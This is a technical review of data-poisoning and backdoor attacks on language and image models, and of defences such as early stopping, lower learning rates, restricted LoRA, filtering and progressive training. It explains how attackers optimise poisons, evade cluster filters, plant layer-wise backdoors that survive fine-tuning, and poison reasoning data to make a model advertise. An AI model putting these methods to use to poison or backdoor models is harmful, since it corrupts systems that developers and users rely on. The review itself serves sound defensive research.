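Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, found a similar trade-off with unlabeled training images. They attacked contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to turn images into lists of numbers called features. The method crops two random regions from each image and adjusts the encoder to give them similar features. Other developers can then build classifiers that use the encoder's features as input.

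In this targeted poisoning attack, the attacker takes the image they want the classifier to get wrong, places it beside an image from the class they want it mistaken for, and publishes the combined image. When the training program crops two regions from it, the crops often land on different halves, so the encoder learns to treat the two original images as similar. With 500 of these combined images added to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the attack worked in eight out of ten trials on one common test dataset.

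A defender here can stop early while training the encoder (normally 300 epochs) or while training the classifier on top of it (normally 100). Either choice reduced both the attack's success and the classifier's accuracy. As in the 2020 study, the results are a set of curves, with no recommended stopping point. Some other defences reduced accuracy far more. Training many encoders on small random samples and combining their classifiers' votes stopped the attack completely, but accuracy fell from about 71% to 43%.

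In this case, halving the encoder's learning rate left the attack's success rate at 0.8. Raising the learning rate fivefold reduced the success rate to 0.5, apparently because the encoder itself got worse. Halving is a small change in a run of 300 epochs, so this is weak evidence about larger cuts.

Liu and colleagues also built a filter that grouped the training images into 100 clusters and discarded the four tightest, because they expected composites containing the same target image to cluster together. The filter worked against the original attack, but they then changed the attack to evade it by randomly cropping the two images before joining them. With a mild crop, the filter missed nearly all of the poisons and the attack still had a high success rate. They made no comparable attempt to evade early stopping.

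### What an attacker who expects early stopping could change

The simplest change an attacker can make is to add more poisons. In full ten-epoch runs of the Tk-Instruct experiments, raising the number of correctly labelled poisons from 100 to 200 and then 400 increased the success rate from 55.6% to 71.6% and then 77.6%. The team did not publish how the two-epoch result changes with the number of poisons, which is what a defender would most like to know. The linear model implies that four times as many poisons would be learned about four times as fast, but the effect may be smaller in real language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), packing more poisons into each poisoned batch only slightly reduced the number of steps the attack needed to succeed.

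An attacker can also choose stronger poisons. Wan and colleagues derived their method from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If $w_T$ is the trigger's weight and $x_T$ the number of times the trigger appears in a text with a positive label, one training step changes $w_T$ in proportion to

$$\frac{x_T}{1+e^{\,w \cdot x}}$$

where $w \cdot x$ is the classifier's score for the whole text, with higher meaning more positive. The change is largest when the text mentions the trigger many times and otherwise looks very negative. So they searched for texts that combine the two, using a language model to judge how negative each one was. One of the resulting poisons names James Bond three times in a single sentence and complains of a lack of energy and tension.

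These poisons should affect the model strongly from the first step, which is what an attacker facing a short schedule wants, but Tk-Instruct still learned them later than it learned the task. That is mildly reassuring for the defender, although the researchers chose the poisons to spread across tasks, not to work early. The selected poisons also did worse than random mislabelled ones on the sentiment datasets (69.2% compared with 83.8%), though they did much better on toxicity (70.7% compared with 37.7%).

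Selecting which examples to poison may help an attacker more in other kinds of training. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Choosing the most influential pairs reduced the share of data the attacker needed from 4–5% to about 0.5%. The poisoning also strengthened with more epochs, so stopping early would presumably weaken it, but making each poisoned example about ten times as effective could offset much of that protection.

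Most of the machinery for optimising poisons against a defender's early checkpoints has existed since 2020. To make a concealed poison, Wallace and colleagues started with a plain one and simulated a single step of the victim's training with the candidate included:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\,\theta_t)$$

They then measured how far the updated parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ had moved towards classifying sentences with the trigger as positive, and replaced one word-piece of the poison at a time to increase that movement, until the poison contained none of the trigger. They averaged the calculation over several surrogate models, trained with different random seeds and stopped at different epochs, because the attacker can't see the victim's parameters.

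This procedure should help poisons withstand early stopping, because it favours poisons that have an effect after one step and already covers a range of stopping points. The researchers designed it this way to make the poisons work on a model they hadn't seen. However, the early-stopping curve in the same paper is for the plain, handwritten poisons, so the paper doesn't show whether poisons made with this procedure could defeat early stopping.

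*Winter Soldier* adjusted each poisoned text until training on it would move a pretrained model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the attacker's secret prompt and response. An attacker who expected early stopping could instead match these directions at the parameters of a surrogate model after one or two epochs of fine-tuning.

Poisons that a model learns within two epochs would also weaken the loss filter, because the two-epoch checkpoint that worked well in the Tk-Instruct experiment would no longer distinguish them from clean examples. The defender could score the data earlier, but when the data was scored before fine-tuning, the filter had to remove 22.4% of it to catch half of the poisons. An attacker who can defeat one of these defences is therefore probably close to defeating the other.

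There appears to be no published test of a text poison optimised to beat early stopping, although one could easily have been missed in a literature this large. Research on detection has tested a comparable attacker. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that looks for recurring phrases that a suspect model produces and its base model doesn't. It also tests an attacker who knew this and spread the biased content over alternative phrases with no words in common. This changed the detector's top candidate in 11 of 12 poisoned models, but lowered the attack's success rate in all 12. The test covers one model family and one training seed, and the attacker didn't know the detector's final rule. An attacker who has to make a poison work in two epochs might face a similar trade-off, such as needing more poisons or more conspicuous ones, but without an experiment the size of that trade-off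 is a guess.

### A recent poison that leaves little room for early stopping

The closest thing to such an experiment is an attack with a different purpose. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) poisoned the data that teaches a language model to reason step by step before it answers. It altered the reasoning in ten of 1,000 worked problems and left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. In one version, the reasoning for ten chemistry problems mentions an invented textbook, *The Organic Chemist*. After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recommended the book in 79% of its answers to questions about chemistry learning materials, although the training data contained no such questions.

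The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know the victim's learning rate or number of epochs, so they didn't tailor the poison to any schedule. Even so, the attack's success rate climbed sharply during training and levelled off around the third or fourth epoch, and the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks followed a similar path. Unlike in the 2020 and 2023 experiments, there was no long stretch when the model had learned the task but not the poison. The normal run in this study lasts only three epochs, so there is little training to cut.

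Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the model learns the reasoning and the poison together because the poison is part of useful reasoning. In the earlier attacks, the mislabelled examples contradicted the rest of the data, so a model had to learn them as exceptions. An altered chemistry solution doesn't contradict the other data, and the model improves by imitating it. Model size may also matter, since larger versions of Qwen2.5 learned both the reasoning and the poison more readily. The researchers didn't present the experiment as a test of early stopping, and they show the epoch-by-epoch results only as a graph, so stopping after one epoch might still offer a modest tradeoff between learning the reasoning and avoiding the poison.

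Filtering didn't do well either. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the poisons also removed 18% of the clean examples, which is worse than removing examples at random. Another filter used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate each piece of reasoning for consistency. At a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean examples, this filter caught 41% of the poisons when the attacker had pasted the advertisement onto the end of the reasoning, but only 18% when another model had blended it in.

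## Fine-tuning with limited capacity, few epochs and low learning rates

Stopping early, lowering the learning rate and training fewer parameters all limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested all three on the same poisoned datasets.

They claim that a pre-trained language model adapts to poisoned data in two stages. In the "moderate-fitting" stage, it learns the main features of the task, which most examples share. In the "overfitting" stage, it also learns the trigger. Limiting the capacity, the number of epochs and the learning rate is meant to keep the model in the first stage.

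Most of the experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of 6,920 film-review sentences. The researchers also used news topics and hate speech. They tried four kinds of trigger:

- a meaningless word, such as "cf"
- a fixed sentence
- a particular grammatical structure, into which a program rewrites the whole text
- the style of the Bible, again by rewriting the whole text

With the word trigger, accuracy rose before the attack success rate did. Early in training, the model represented negative reviews that contained a trigger much like other negative reviews. By the end, the triggered reviews had split off into four clusters, one for each trigger word.

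### Fewer trainable parameters

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the pre-trained model and trains a small add-on. The best-known version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768 and the inner dimension of $BA$, called the rank, is 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Adapter tuning inserts small trainable layers into the model, and prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors that the model processes along with the text.

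Ordinary LoRA and adapters did not protect RoBERTa well. Zhu and colleagues argue that LoRA limits each layer's update separately but not all the layers together. They therefore joined all of the add-on's parameters into one long vector $V$ and generated it through a bottleneck:

$$V = P_2(h), \qquad h = \sigma(P_1(E))$$

$E$ is a trainable vector, $P_1$ compresses it to one or a few numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and $P_2$ expands the result to the length of $V$. With adapters and the word trigger, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to four cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

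The paper describes this as reducing the model's capacity, but the formula suggests that it works at least partly by slowing training down. $P_2$ is trainable and has at least one weight for every entry of $V$, so even a bottleneck of one number can produce almost any $V$. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $V$, one gradient step on the weights of $P_2$ moves $V$ by

$$\Delta V = -\eta \, \lVert h \rVert^2 g$$

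Leaving aside bias terms and changes to $h$, the step is proportional to $\lVert h \rVert^2$, which is a sum over the bottleneck's entries. Going from 32 entries to four therefore makes the step about eight times smaller, if the entries are of similar size. This is much like cutting the learning rate. If this explanation is right, a model with a narrow bottleneck might still learn the trigger in a long enough run.

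### What each restriction achieved

These are the results on SST-2 for two of the triggers:

| Setting | Sentence trigger: success | Accuracy | Bible style: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, bottleneck 32 | 100% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 94.7% |
| LoRA, bottleneck 1 | 42.2% | 92.8% | 60.9% | 91.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 99.9% | 94.9% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 epochs | 87.0% | 93.0% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
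| 1 epoch | 35.2% | 90.8% | 61.8% | 93.8% |
| 10 epochs, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 94.1% | 93.0% | 61.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 epochs, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 60.8% | 91.6% | 42.2% | 91.8% |

Every restriction helps, but none reliably stops the attack, and the best one depends on the trigger. Limiting training to two epochs, which removed most of the backdoor from Tk-Instruct, left the sentence trigger working 87% of the time. On the news dataset, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate weakened the grammatical trigger much.

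The table is also relevant to why the lower learning rate did worse in the Tk-Instruct experiment. The sentence-trigger runs with fewer epochs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so two epochs at that rate have the same product of learning rate and epochs as ten at $10^{-6}$. Accuracy was 93.0% in both runs, as the linear model predicts, but the attack success rate was 87.0% with two epochs and 94.1% with ten. The product is also the same for one epoch at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and ten at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, where the attack success rates differed more, at 35.2% and 60.8% respectively.

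Since accuracy was so similar, ordinary mistakes are a less likely explanation here than in the earlier experiment, and a low learning rate may really favour this trigger. But the paper gives no error bars, and the Bible-style results show no such penalty. In those results, the success rate rises with the product, whichever factor the researchers changed.

### Compared with filters

Zhu and colleagues compared their restrictions with four detection defences used to filter the training data. ONION, which removes words that don't fit their context, did about as well against the word trigger (10.2% attack success, compared with 7.9% for the restrictions). Against the other three triggers, attack success stayed above 80% with every filter but fell to about 42% with the restrictions.

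This comparison makes the restrictions look better than they would in practice, because it uses a different setting for each attack and a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Using LoRA with a bottleneck of one for every attack gives 11.6%, 42.1%, 42.2% and 60.9%, which is still much better than these filters on all of them except the word trigger.

Other filters do better. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests CUBE, which clusters the training examples to find poisons, on BERT, an older model. With CUBE, attacks still succeeded 37.9% of the time with a sentence trigger, 45.6% with a grammatical trigger and 22.4% with a style trigger. A keyword filter that had failed completely against the sentence trigger on RoBERTa cut that trigger's success rate to 33.1% on BERT. Filtering and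 restricted training therefore look roughly comparable on these tasks, although CUBE requires extra computing because it retrains the model.

### Adding more poison

Zhu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of SST-2 while training LoRA for ten epochs with a bottleneck of one.

| Poisoned share | Word trigger: success | Grammatical trigger: success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.2% | – |
| 5% | 11.0% | – |
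| 7.5% | 11.5% | – |
| 10% | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| 12.5% | 14.5% | 48.4% |
| 15% | – | 53.8% |
| 17.5% | – | 61.6% |
| 20% | – | 65.9% |

Using five times as much poison barely raised the word trigger's success rate. Much of that rate may come from the model's normal errors rather than the backdoor, because a model with 92.5% accuracy misclassifies about one ordinary review in 13.

Doubling the poison's share from 10% to 20% raised the grammatical trigger's success rate from 42.1% to 65.9%. This is close to the 66.5% that the linear model predicts from the 10% result if the success rate is treated as the fraction of the poison learned. The match could be luck, since a success rate doesn't measure learning directly.

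These are large amounts of poison. Even 2.5% of SST-2 is 173 sentences, and 20% is nearly 1,400, whereas the plain James Bond attack needed less than 0.1% of its dataset. An attacker who can add only a little poison would probably gain more by choosing a trigger that changes the whole text. The experiment tested only the bottleneck, so it doesn't show how much poison would defeat a one-epoch run.

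### The cost to rare parts of the task

In another experiment, the researchers mixed the 6,920 film-review sentences with 464 news items and trained one model to do both tasks. They wanted to show that the two stages occur with any pair of unequal features. The results are also a good measure of what a defender gives up.

Narrowing the LoRA bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy on reviews only from 94.6% to 92.2%, but accuracy on news fell from 95.4% to 71.2%. A very low learning rate gave similar accuracies of 91.9% on reviews and 69.1% on news. The news items were legitimate and made up 6% of the data. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the loss, because most test examples would be reviews.

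### An image model

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG16, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. When the trigger was a small patch and the learning rate was low, the network learned the real task in the first few epochs and the trigger later. Stopping after five epochs at the low rate gave partial protection but lowered accuracy somewhat. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, neither fewer epochs nor a lower rate helped.

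The patch result is the opposite of the finding in Anti-Backdoor Learning, where networks learned backdoors first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the difference, because their network could already extract ordinary image features, which made the real task easier to learn than it is from scratch. They also used a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

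### What later work confirmed and corrected

The main experiments include no adaptive attack. All four triggers come from earlier papers, and the closest the researchers came to testing an attacker who responds to the defence was adding more poison.

Wu and colleagues challenge the claim that models learn the trigger after the real task. They analysed BERT's outputs by frequency, meaning how abruptly the output changes as the input changes. Neural networks tend to fit low-frequency rules first, and a rule such as "any text with this word is positive" is low-frequency because it is simple. With both word and sentence triggers, BERT's error on the backdoor fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly, while its error on the real task declined slowly.

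The two findings are closer than they seem. The early fluctuation is compatible with a short period in which the model has learned some of the task but little of the trigger. The models also differ, and Wu and colleagues measured output errors instead of accuracy and attack success. Still, fine-tuning probably doesn't always follow a strict order of two stages.

Wu and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, got discouraging results from LoRA alone. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the word trigger's success rate from 98% to 17%, but the success rates for the sentence, grammatical and style triggers were 94%, 78% and 94%. Wu and colleagues conclude that limiting capacity needs settings carefully tuned to each attack, and that it becomes harder as models grow. Their method, MuScleLoRA, rescales part of LoRA to speed up learning of the real task, and steers each update using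 a small set of examples known to be clean. It reduced the four rates on Llama-2 to between 11% and 39%, with accuracy above 94%.

Limiting capacity has some theoretical support. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed very wide networks in which LoRA replaces full fine-tuning in one layer. A low rank removes many of the directions in which that layer can learn, and raising the rank brings LoRA closer to full fine-tuning. They predicted that LoRA would resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning but resist availability poisons less well, and their experimental results matched.

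### When the backdoor is already in the model

This advice assumes a clean pre-trained model and poisoned fine-tuning data. But an attacker can also publish a model that contains a backdoor and wait for others to fine-tune it on clean data. The opposite advice then applies, because small updates preserve the backdoor.

The linear model shows why. The poison's parameter starts at 1 instead of 0, and if the trigger never appears in the clean data, training doesn't change that parameter. In a real network, the trigger shares parameters with the task, so large updates can accidentally disrupt the trigger's effect.

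In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted such a backdoor in BERT without knowing what the model would later be used for. During pre-training, they taught it to produce a fixed output vector whenever a rare symbol appeared. After ordinary fine-tuning, the triggers worked more than 90% of the time on all three text tasks. Raising the learning rate sharply reduced the attack success rate, though very high learning rates could also hurt clean accuracy. Triggers that appeared in the fine-tuning data were much less reliable, as the linear model would suggest.

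On VGG16, the learning rate mattered less. Pruning was a better defence on BERT. Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean text, then fine-tuning again, cut the attack success rates on film reviews from 100% to 9% and from 93% to 13%. Accuracy fell by about one point.

Kurita and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning with higher learning rates removes planted backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack designed to survive this. Fine-tuning mostly changes a model's upper layers, where earlier attacks left their backdoors. The new attack attaches a classifier to the output of every layer while planting the backdoor, so that even the lowest layers learn to respond to the trigger.

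At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the layer-wise attack and two older ones all survived fine-tuning. By $7 \times 10^{-5}$, the older attacks worked less than half the time. At $10^{-4}$, they succeeded 12% and 18% of the time on SST-2, little more than the 9% error of a clean model, while the layer-wise attack still succeeded 56.5% of the time. Beyond that rate BERT no longer learned the task properly, so the defender could not raise it further. The layer-wise attack was weaker on long reviews, with success rates of 15% and 44% depending on which dataset the attacker had used. Even so, the attackers clearly anticipated a change in the learning rate and overcame it, though they did so by editing the model's weights, not by poisoning its training data.

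Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also preserves inherited backdoors. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, planted a sentence trigger in LLaMA and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews. Full fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success rate to 14.2%, but the rate stayed at 100% with LoRA and three other parameter-efficient methods. The difference was smaller on BERT, where a word trigger worked 77.6% of the time after full fine-tuning and 99.7% after LoRA.

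A modified LoRA may fix some of this. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes a regularised version that, when combined with a LoRA variant called DoRA, reduced attack success rates from near 100% to single or low double digits. Larger updates weren't always better. In one test, a very large scaling factor pushed the attack success rate back up to 69.2%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that backdoor detectors do much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more lightly or more heavily than usual, so a developer who scans a downloaded model before choosing a schedule could miss a backdoor.

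The hardest case is when a developer trusts neither the model nor the data, since a gentle schedule preserves a backdoor already in the model and an aggressive schedule may teach it a new one. Wu and colleagues list this case as needing further work. One option is to first prune the model and fully fine-tune it on a small trusted dataset, then train it gently on the untrusted data.

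## Availability poisons made to be learned first

Researchers have tried to design availability poisons that beat early stopping, which the plain text poisons in the earlier experiments were not designed to do. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, looked for image poisons that a network learns within the first few epochs, so that even the best checkpoint of the run is a poor classifier.

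These poisons are unlearnable examples, so the attacker is the owner of the images, and the defender is someone who has scraped them and wants to train an accurate classifier on them. The owner can alter every image before publishing it, in which case a filter that removed every poisoned image would leave the defender with no data.

The owner also needs to alter nearly every image. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered with a common type of poison. When every training image was poisoned, the network classified 19.9% of clean test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. When a fifth of the training images were clean, it classified 83.9% correctly, not far below the 92.4% it reached when all of them were clean.

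### How to perturb the images

The owner adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to each image $x$ and keeps the correct label $y$. In most of these experiments, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. The perturbation can differ for each image ("sample-wise") or be the same for every image in a class ("class-wise").

Error-minimising perturbations make the training loss as low as possible:

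$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a surrogate model, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The owner alternates between training the surrogate on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower the surrogate's loss further. A network that later trains on these images can classify nearly all of them correctly from the perturbations alone, so training does little to teach it what a cat looks like.

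Error-maximising perturbations do the reverse. The owner trains a surrogate on clean images, then changes each image in small steps to make the surrogate misclassify it. A photograph of a cat may gain faint features that networks associate with dogs while keeping the label "cat". A network that learns to link those features with "cat" will tend to misclassify clean photographs of dogs, which may be why these poisons can push accuracy below chance.

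Synthetic perturbations can be made without a surrogate model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made "region" noise by dividing the image into equal patches and shifting the colour of each patch at random, using one pattern per class. They chose coarse patches because convolutional networks seem to favour local features. They also made smooth, low-frequency patterns, which such networks tend to learn easily.

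### Peak accuracy and final accuracy

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 25 differently poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped to 0.01 halfway through. They recorded clean test accuracy at the end of the run (final accuracy) and the highest clean test accuracy at any epoch (peak accuracy). Final accuracy measures the poison's effect after a full run, and peak accuracy is the most that early stopping could recover on this schedule.

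| Poison | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-maximising, 100 steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| 1 region | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 4 regions | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 regions | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 128 regions | 44.26% | 12.22% |
| 1,024 regions (every pixel separate) | 66.58% | 11.64% |

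Of the 25 poisons, the 250-step error-maximising poison produces the lowest final accuracy but only the 15th-lowest peak accuracy. A defender who stops training on it at about epoch 8 gets a classifier that is right seven times as often as the one at the end of the run. The four-region poison produces the lowest peak accuracy, although making it takes only a few random numbers per class.

Early stopping doesn't restore the full value of the data in any of these cases. Even 57% is far below the roughly 92% that a ResNet-18 reaches on clean images. But a data owner who saw only the final accuracy of 8% would badly overestimate the protection.

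Making the adversarial attack stronger didn't reliably lower the peak. Images from the 250-step attack fooled four other networks 92% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the 100-step attack, but the 250-step poison had the higher peak. Another attack, which combined colour shifts, spatial distortion and pixel changes, fooled those networks 91% of the time, and its peak was still 80%.

### Does fast learning cause a low peak?

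The researchers measured how fast a network learned each poison by noting the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5. Poisons that the network learned faster tended to have lower peaks.

In the linear model of learning speed, a network that learns the poison first still learns the clean pattern later. But here the perturbation and the picture predict the same label, so learning the perturbation first plausibly weakens later learning from the picture. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's push on the score for its correct class is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that class. At the start, with ten classes, $p$ is about 0.1 and the push is about 0.9. Once the perturbation has raised $p$ to 0.99, the push is 0.01, which is 90 times weaker and leaves little to drive learning from the picture.

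The region poisons only partly fit this account. Networks generally learned them faster as the number of regions grew, but the peak was lowest at 4 and 16 regions and then rose to 66.58% at 1,024. So among the finer patterns, faster learning went with a higher peak.

The one-region poison is weak because it has too few colour shifts to give each of the ten classes its own. Each of the three colour channels can only go up or down, which gives eight possible shifts. At least two classes must share one, so the network has to use the image itself to tell them apart.

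Part of the correlation between slow learning and high peak accuracy may also come from poisons that don't work. Training loss falls whether the network learns the poison or real image features. If a poison doesn't work, the network has to learn CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, which is slow and produces high accuracy. One error-maximising poison that only shifted colours hardly worked, with a peak accuracy of 87.09% and a final accuracy of 86.93%. Poisons like this would create a link between slow learning and high peaks even if speed made no difference among the poisons that do work.

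An owner who wants a design rule still needs an experiment that makes the network learn one poison faster, changes little else, and tests whether the peak falls. Comparing 25 poisons that differ in pattern, method and how they assign perturbations to images can't isolate the effect of speed. The speed measure is also coarse, because nearly 85% of the poisons crossed the threshold within ten epochs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe their synthetic poisons as a first step and note that the region patterns are slightly visible.

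### Choosing a checkpoint without clean data

A defender can reach peak accuracy only by finding the best epoch. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe early stopping as a passive defence, because developers routinely keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy even when they don't suspect an attack. In the experiment, however, the peak was identified using the clean test set. Someone who has only the scraped images would have to validate on some of those, and they are all poisoned.

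Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, measured how misleading validation on poisoned images can be. For each of five poisons, validation accuracy was at least 99.98% on poisoned images but between 10% and 15% on clean ones. An unsuspecting developer would keep one of the worst checkpoints and think it was excellent. The peak figures are therefore a best case for the defender, because they assume the best checkpoint is chosen.

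A small clean set would still be enough to tell an accuracy of 57% from one of 8%, though not to find the exact peak. The standard error of an accuracy near 57% is about five percentage points with 100 correctly labelled clean images, and about 11 with 20. Anyone can collect 100 pictures of cats, trucks and so on. A clean set for a face recogniser would be harder to collect, because the defender needs unaltered photographs of the same people whose photographs the owner is protecting.

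The defender can also detect that a dataset is poisoned without having any clean images. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 and on six poisoned versions. It fitted only 46.5% of the clean training images, but between 78% and 100% of the poisoned ones. A small two-layer network separated them more clearly, fitting 57% of the clean images and at least 97.5% of the images in every poisoned version. This test can show the defender that the validation accuracy is unreliable, but not which epoch to keep.

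### Searching over learning rates as well

The four-region poison keeps accuracy low throughout one particular schedule, and the defender is free to use another. Zhu and colleagues tried initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and recorded the highest clean test accuracy at any point in any of the four runs. These are their results for ResNet-18 next to the earlier peaks:

| Poison | Peak on one schedule (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Highest over four learning rates (Zhu and colleagues) |
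|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.8% | 40.8% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| 4 regions | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| 16 regions | 24.5% | 35.8% |
| Class-wise random noise (every pixel separate) | 66.6% | 79.3% |

Every figure in the second column is higher, by 5 to 16 points. Some of the difference may come from the poisons, which each team made itself, and from the learning rate, which the teams lowered at different epochs. The second column also assumes a more powerful oracle, which picks the best of 400 epochs across four runs.

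The four-region poison is still fairly effective. Models trained on it reached a peak accuracy of between 30% and 36% on all five architectures that Zhu and colleagues tried, including a vision transformer. Class-wise random noise was much less reliable. A DenseNet trained on it reached 80.6% accuracy by the end of an ordinary run, without early stopping or a change of learning rate.

They report that peaks were much higher at a learning rate of 0.0001 than at 0.01, although 0.0001 was too low for training on clean images to converge. This is surprising if the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product, because then a lower rate should delay the peak without raising it. It is also the opposite of what one would expect from Li, Wei and Ma's patch experiment, in which a low initial rate made the network learn the patch sooner.

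One possible explanation is the spacing of the measurements. With batches of 128 images, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps. At a high learning rate, accuracy might peak and fall within a single epoch, and a check at the end of the epoch would miss the peak. A lower rate spreads the same learning over several epochs. If this is right, a defender could get some of the benefit at the ordinary rate by saving checkpoints more often. Neither study tested this.

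Changing the images works better than changing the schedule for some of these poisons. Zhu and colleagues combined strong augmentation (random cropping, flipping, recolouring and greyscale) with adversarial noise that made the perturbations harder for a simple network to fit. ResNet-18 then reached 93.5% accuracy on the 16-region poison and 88.0% on the sample-wise error-minimising poison, compared with 35.8% and 40.8% in the learning-rate search. On the error-maximising poison it reached 61.2%, about the same as in the search.

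### Slowing down the lower layers

Dang and colleagues designed a more elaborate schedule called progressive staged training. They had noticed that accuracy on clean images rises for the first few epochs, while the network learns from both the image content and the perturbations. In their ResNet-18 example, training accuracy rose sharply after the third epoch and test accuracy collapsed.

To find out which layers were responsible, they trained one network on clean images, transplanted parts of it into new networks, and trained those on poisoned images. Transplanting and freezing the first two of the original network's four blocks made the new network do much better on clean test images than transplanting the last two did. Good upper layers apparently don't help much if the lower layers pass them perturbation features. The schedule therefore slows the lower layers first.

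It also needs a signal for when to do so. Dang and colleagues use one that needs no clean images, based on how tightly the network's internal representations cluster by class. Perturbations are simple and uniform, so a network that relies on them forms tight, well-separated clusters. After each epoch, the program takes 1,000 poisoned training images, reduces their representations near the output to two dimensions, and computes

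$$\text{ACM} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{d_{ij}}{\xi_i r_i + \xi_j r_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $d_{ij}$ is the smallest distance between an image in class $i$ and one in class $j$. For each class, $r_i$ is the average distance from its centre and $\xi_i$ the largest. The name stands for Activation Cluster Measurement. Training then goes like this:

1. Train for one epoch, multiplying the learning rate of each layer $i$ by a factor $\alpha_i$. At first every $\alpha_i$ is 1, which is ordinary training.
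2. Compute the ACM. If it is at or below a threshold (0.00026 in the experiments), save a checkpoint and continue.
3. If it is above the threshold, return to the last saved checkpoint, add one to a counter $\tau$, and recalculate the factors:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{\,i/(\beta\tau) - l}}$$

4. Once $\tau$ reaches $1/\beta - 1$, stop going back and train to the end with the factors as they are.

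Here $l$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the share of layers that each alarm slows down. With 20 layers and $\beta = 1/5$, the first alarm cuts the learning rates of layers 1 to 3 to less than 1% of normal and halves the rate of layer 4, while layers 5 and up stay above 99%. Each further alarm moves this boundary up by four layers, until only the top fifth of the network trains at full speed.

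For CIFAR-10, Dang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1/2, which allows only one alarm. The "progressive" schedule then amounts to training normally until the alarm, going back to the last checkpoint, and nearly freezing the lower half of the network for the rest of the run.

They tested the schedule alone and as part of a full pipeline, which adds random colour changes and greyscale and then fine-tunes the whole network. The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 were:

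| Training data | Ordinary training | Schedule alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.4% | 82.4% | 93.8% |
| Error-minimising | 19.9% | 58.6% | 87.1% |
| Error-minimising, hardened against adversarial training | 21.9% | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Error-maximising | 6.8% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Synthetic | 13.7% | 42.7% | 79.7% |
| One altered pixel per image | 21.7% | 53.3% | 76.2% |

(Adversarial training, a common defence against these poisons, adds worst-case noise to the images during training.)

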